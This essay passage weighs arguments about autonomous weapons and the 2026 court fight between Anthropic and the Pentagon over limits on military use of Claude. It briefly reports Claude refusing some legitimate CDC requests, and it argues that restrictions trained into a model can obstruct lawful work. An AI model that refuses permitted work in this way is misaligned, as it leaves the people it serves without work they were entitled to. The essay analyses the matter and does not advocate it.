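In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow makes a different argument against autonomous weapons from his 2007 one about the responsibility gap. He concedes that the case for letting weapons choose targets in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but he still thinks such weapons are wrong in themselves because they fail to respect the people they attack. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel to argue that even a soldier who may lawfully kill an enemy must relate to him as a person, which a machine that selects someone to kill cannot do.

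The obvious reply is that a commander decides to send the weapon, just as a gunner fires a shell at people he will never see. Sparrow accepts that his view has weaker foundations than some critics have claimed, but thinks they are strong enough to support a ban. He distinguishes autonomous weapons from automatic ones such as Phalanx, a gun that defends ships. He calls a weapon autonomous only if some uncertainty remains about what it will attack, and why, even when it works perfectly.

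Patriot probably falls on the automatic side of that line. Its crews thought they were firing at missiles with nobody inside, so it would be odd to accuse them of disrespecting a pilot they did not know was there. Their case still raises a difficulty for Sparrow, because a human decision conveys little respect for a person who appears on the screen only as a missile symbol. If respect requires attention to the people at risk, the officials who left the criteria too broad and the identification faults unfixed had far more opportunity to show it than the crew did. An exemption for weapons aimed only at missiles also looks less safe given this record, because the weapon must first distinguish a missile from an aircraft.

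Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that philosophers have no good reason for judging autonomous weapons more harshly than autonomous cars. Both may malfunction or be hacked. Distinguishing a soldier from a civilian is difficult, but so is driving through a city where pedestrians appear unexpectedly and other drivers break the rules. Some critics compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who keeps the laws of war but does not care about the people he kills. Dombrovszki replies that a car may also have to make a life-or-death decision without caring about anyone.

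He is right that a lack of moral feeling cannot by itself distinguish a weapon from a car. Patriot also failed in some of the same ways as the cars in Tempe and Key Largo, because its designers relied on people to catch errors that people are bad at catching. But Dombrovszki's argument concerns future weapons with no human supervisor, and the record of a crewed battery cannot establish how well those weapons would perform.

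He is less convincing when he argues that a malfunctioning weapon would probably harm only combatants because it would operate only in militarised zones. The Vincennes was in a conflict zone when it shot down the airliner. Its crew made the error, but the case shows that civilians may be present where a weapon is operating.

There are also two practical reasons to be stricter with weapons. The first is that a driverless taxi can be tested for millions of miles on the streets where it will carry passengers, whereas Patriot met only nine enemy missiles during the invasion, and an enemy can change its missiles or tactics before the next war. The second is secrecy. The victims' side in Key Largo could put evidence about Autopilot before a jury, but White's family could not do so with Patriot's software. Dombrovszki could answer that this is a reason to investigate weapons more openly, not to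 ban them. Outside experts with security clearance could do some of that work, but an army will seldom publish details of how its air defences fail, because an enemy could exploit them.

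## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the limits on military AI

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, fought over the terms of a software contract, not a particular robot or weapon. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for anything lawful. Unlike Raytheon, which had supplied the Patriot system and left the Army to decide when to use it, Anthropic wanted some say over how its product was used.

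Claude could still become part of an autonomous weapon. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how an armed force could use it to identify a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack are met, and launch a strike.

### From a contract clause to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for military work allowed some uses, including offensive cyber operations, that Anthropic prohibited for its commercial customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove the remaining limits, and Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two.

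| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" |
| 9 January 2026 | Defence secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
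| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws |
| 26 March | A judge in California temporarily blocks the bans and one designation |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

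A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from its systems, including products that reach it through other contractors. At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened nearly the opposite, saying he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon.

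Negotiations continued after the designation. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had written the memorandum that described the company as a hostile party and an unacceptable security threat.

### The company's control over Claude

Anthropic restricts Claude partly through training, which makes the model refuse certain tasks, and partly through a usage policy that customers agree to follow. The two military bans were in the usage policy. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

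Michael warned in his memorandum that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that a model does not change once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down. The government produced no evidence to the contrary. In court it argued instead that Anthropic might build something unwelcome into the next version before delivering it.

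That is real control, like a car manufacturer's control over the next software update. The D.C. Circuit gave it weight because the Pentagon cannot keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, and any company that trains a model has the same control. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect, so the justification for singling out Anthropic depended on whether officials could trust the company.

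They pointed to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

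Neither incident comes close to sabotage. But the first shows that restrictions trained into a model can obstruct legitimate work, and a commander might reasonably be uneasy about a supplier that asks questions about an operation. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception to one of the bans. If that account is accurate, the proposal was a bad idea, because a crew as pressed for time as the one that shot down the Tornado could not wait to reach a supplier by phone.

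| Question | Claude in the Pentagon's systems |
|---|---|
| Who could give it orders? | Military users and contractors |
| Who could stop it? | The Pentagon; Anthropic could only decline to supply later versions |
| Who set its limits? | Anthropic, through training and contract terms; the Pentagon, through its own policies |
| Who answered afterwards? | The Pentagon had to justify its measures in two courts; neither case concerned an injury that Claude had caused |

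### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review decisions under one of the two laws. The courts considered many of the same events and reached opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
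| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Constitutional because of the urgency; any breach of the Act was harmless |
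| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. The First Amendment protects speech on public issues from government retaliation, and she found direct evidence of retaliation in the government's own statements. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was being hostile through the press. Yet the company had received a Top Secret clearance while the same two restrictions were in force.

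Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, since it could easily have corrected the mistake about shutting Claude down remotely. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing the contract term. On the issue of notice, they pointed out that Anthropic had received the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March and responded to them, and that Hegseth had then refused to change his mind.

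The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on motive. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The rulings differ on motive partly because Lin was judging a wider set of measures. Barring the federal housing finance agency from using Claude does not protect a weapon, nor does barring a defence contractor from using it for unrelated work, so retaliation explains those orders much better than security does. The motive for the exclusion from military systems is harder to judge. The Pentagon might well have dropped a supplier that quietly refused an essential term, but that does not explain why it also called the company a security risk.

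### The meaning of "manipulate"

The 2018 Act lets an agency exclude a product if someone might manipulate its design or operation so as to "deny" its function. The majority read both words neutrally, taking "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" to mean decline to allow it. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse tasks, and the majority held that its motives, even if noble, are irrelevant to the definition.

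Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the other terms in the list, which include sabotage and the malicious addition of unwanted functions, and concluded that it covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. By the same reasoning, if a law punished anyone who "poisons, fouls or otherwise treats" a well, hardly anyone would think it was meant for an engineer who treats the water with chlorine.

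The statute's wording partly supports the majority. "Maliciously" qualifies only one item in the list, and Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 although the older law refers to an adversary. But the majority's broad definition covers nearly every supplier of AI models, because they all train their products to refuse some requests. An official could choose which of them to call a security risk. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

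*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a means of coercing contractors. The ruling could also give suppliers with doubts about a military use less reason to mention them, if openness brings the same penalty as sabotage. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly in a contract, which let the Pentagon plan around them.

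Anthropic has petitioned for either the same three judges or the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and leaves an American company with less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements about the Act indicate a different purpose.

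The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for such a prediction. The designation under the 2018 Act stands until the court acts.

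### Why a government might refuse a supplier's limits

The government bases its position on elections. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which can forbid a weapon or refuse to fund it, but they do not choose Anthropic's managers. Amodei accepted part of this argument when he wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

If Anthropic may forbid two military uses of its software, other suppliers may forbid more. A company with different politics could forbid the military to use its software to defend an ally the company disliked. Many people who welcome Anthropic's restrictions would find that outrageous, and they need a principle that permits Anthropic's restrictions but not that one.

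Limits set by each company could also be hard to follow in practice. A warship's defences might use models from four companies, each with its own definition of lethal autonomous warfare. One definition might allow the software to fire at an incoming missile but not at a boat with a crew, while another might allow both if an officer is watching. The officers would have to know all four definitions before an attack began. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes a similar warning from the D.C. Circuit's majority about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

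Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same point about suppliers that keep control over lawful military uses of software a mission depends on. He filed a brief for the government and disagrees with Lin's decision, but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

That concession matters because the democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. An elected government can keep full authority over its wars without controlling what every company agrees to sell. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

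### Why a supplier might refuse

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and not from second-guessing military expertise. Similarly, a tyre manufacturer can rate its tyres for 190 km/h because it knows how the rubber behaves at higher speeds, without telling drivers where to go.

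Sebastian Köhler's comparison with dog breeders implies that a supplier in this position has a duty to warn the buyer, and arguably to refuse the sale. A refusal can be more effective than a warning. For example, John Hawley's 1992 warning about the Patriot missile system's automatic mode did not prevent the shootdowns of 2003.

But a supplier does not know everything that determines whether a weapon is safe. Suppose a model correctly classifies 99 per cent of military vehicles and 99 per cent of civilian ones, and a commander considers using it in two places:

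| | Ordinary road | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles examined | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Military vehicles among them | 100 | 5,000 |
| Military vehicles it identifies as military | 99 | 4,950 |
| Civilian vehicles it mistakes for military | 99 | 50 |
| Civilian share of its targets | 50% | 1% |

The software is equally accurate in both places, but on the ordinary road half of the vehicles it selects are civilian. The supplier is well placed to measure the error rate, but the armed forces know much more about where they will use the weapon and what else is on the road. A complete ban may therefore be too strict for some uses, and a right to every lawful use may be too loose for others. A contract could instead require both sides to test the model under the conditions of each proposed use and agree in advance on an acceptable error rate.

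Anthropic's refusal to support mass surveillance rests less on technical knowledge. The company said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its larger complaint was that Congress wrote the surveillance laws before AI could analyse so much personal data. That complaint may be right, but an AI company has no special authority to decide the matter. It can still decline the work as a matter of conscience, as a printer can turn down a pamphlet.

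In either case, the refusal limits only the company's own product. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. If Claude's replacement is less reliable, the refusal may have made autonomous weapons more dangerous. That would be uncomfortable for Anthropic, but it would be odd to conclude that a company must sell a product for a use it considers unsafe because a competitor will.

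### When the legislature has set no rule

Terms that allow "any lawful use" leave the limits to lawmakers, so they protect people only as well as the law does. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, no act of Congress prohibited lethal autonomous weapons or required a human to approve each attack. The laws of war, which did apply, forbid attacks aimed at civilians and require commanders to take precautions, but they do not specify how often a targeting model may be wrong.

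The government's view is that the president decides where Congress has not. This is democratic in that voters can remove him, and Congress can pass a law if it dislikes what he does. But Congress may have failed to act because it could not agree or had not considered the matter, so its inaction is not evidence that the public approves. The next election may come long after the weapons are in use.

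The supplier's view has a different weakness, which is that if contract terms are the only firm limit, a company's managers in effect make public policy and can change it in the next negotiation. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions when the Pentagon objected. It might have kept the other two for years or abandoned them after a quarter of poor financial results, and the public would have had no vote on the decision.

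Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Anthropic had prohibited both uses. Taken at face value, Parnell's statement means that the two sides accepted the same limits at the time and were fighting over who had the right to set them. That right still mattered because the Pentagon could later change its intentions without asking anyone.

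### Pentagon policy and the defence bill

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Some defensive systems, such as those that intercept missiles under an operator's supervision, are exempt from these reviews.

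These are useful checks, but the directive is executive policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress has mostly asked for information. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and a 2024 law requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators may learn from these reports that the Pentagon has relaxed a limit, but they would have to pass a new law to restore it.

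The Pentagon's policies also depend on people to carry them out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI by February 2026. In September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

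Congress had a chance to set firmer rules in the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee backed provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee had sent its version of the bill to the Senate on 16 June, and the House of Representatives passed another on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated from the two versions. A committee's provision binds the Pentagon only if it is in the bill that becomes law.

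The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also covers what autonomous machines should be able to do. Its contents list includes standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones and "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels. Lawmakers can therefore influence these machines by telling the Pentagon what to develop and buy, as well as through prohibitions.

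### Agreements between governments

A national law would not bind other countries' armed forces. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years at United Nations talks in Geneva, held under a treaty on conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single military power can keep a strict limit out of any agreed text. Countries that want a strict limit could negotiate a separate treaty, but the powers most likely to build the weapons could decline to join.

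The United States and China may have reached a narrower understanding. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Even in writing, "involved" would be a weak standard, because it could cover an officer who only chose the target area a week earlier. Neither government could easily check the other's compliance, since the same drone can attack with or without human approval, depending on its software. A public promise could still be useful inside the United States, because Congress could ask the Pentagon how it was complying. The promise would also overlap considerably with the first of the two restrictions that Anthropic had refused to drop.

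### From human control to democratic control

The two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, could also apply to the government that orders a military operation. A weapon may respond perfectly to its commander's reasons even if the commander ignores the public's. For democratic control, the weapon would also have to respond to the public's reasons, through laws and budgets, and an official would have to understand the weapon well enough to justify its use to elected representatives.

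Governments have always needed large numbers of people to fight for them, and those people can refuse an unlawful order or leak it. A government with enough autonomous weapons would need far fewer people. Software refuses only what someone has trained or programmed it to refuse, so whoever decides what it refuses takes over a small part of the role that soldiers' consciences used to play. It would be unwise to leave that decision entirely to a company or to the officials who give the orders.

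Mass surveillance is also a problem for the argument from elections. The government claims authority because voters can remove it, but if it can monitor journalists, opponents and protest organisers at very low cost, it can make its removal less likely. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on how democracies use AI. Even a government that seems unlikely to abuse such powers should not be their only judge, because they could weaken the elections that keep it in check.

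Democratic control has drawbacks. Secrecy would confine much of the scrutiny to closed committees, and a legislature may approve something terrible. Legislatures also act slowly, while a company may release a new model every few months, so a law should set conditions that outlast any one model, such as where a weapon may select its own targets, what testing it must pass and which official must sign its authorization.

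Suppose Congress allowed autonomous weapons to attack warships on the open sea but required a human to decide on every attack in a city. Anthropic could still decline to supply Claude for naval use if it thought the model unreliable, and the Pentagon could then buy from a competitor. But the rule on cities would apply whichever company supplied the model, and Anthropic could not waive it to win back a contract.
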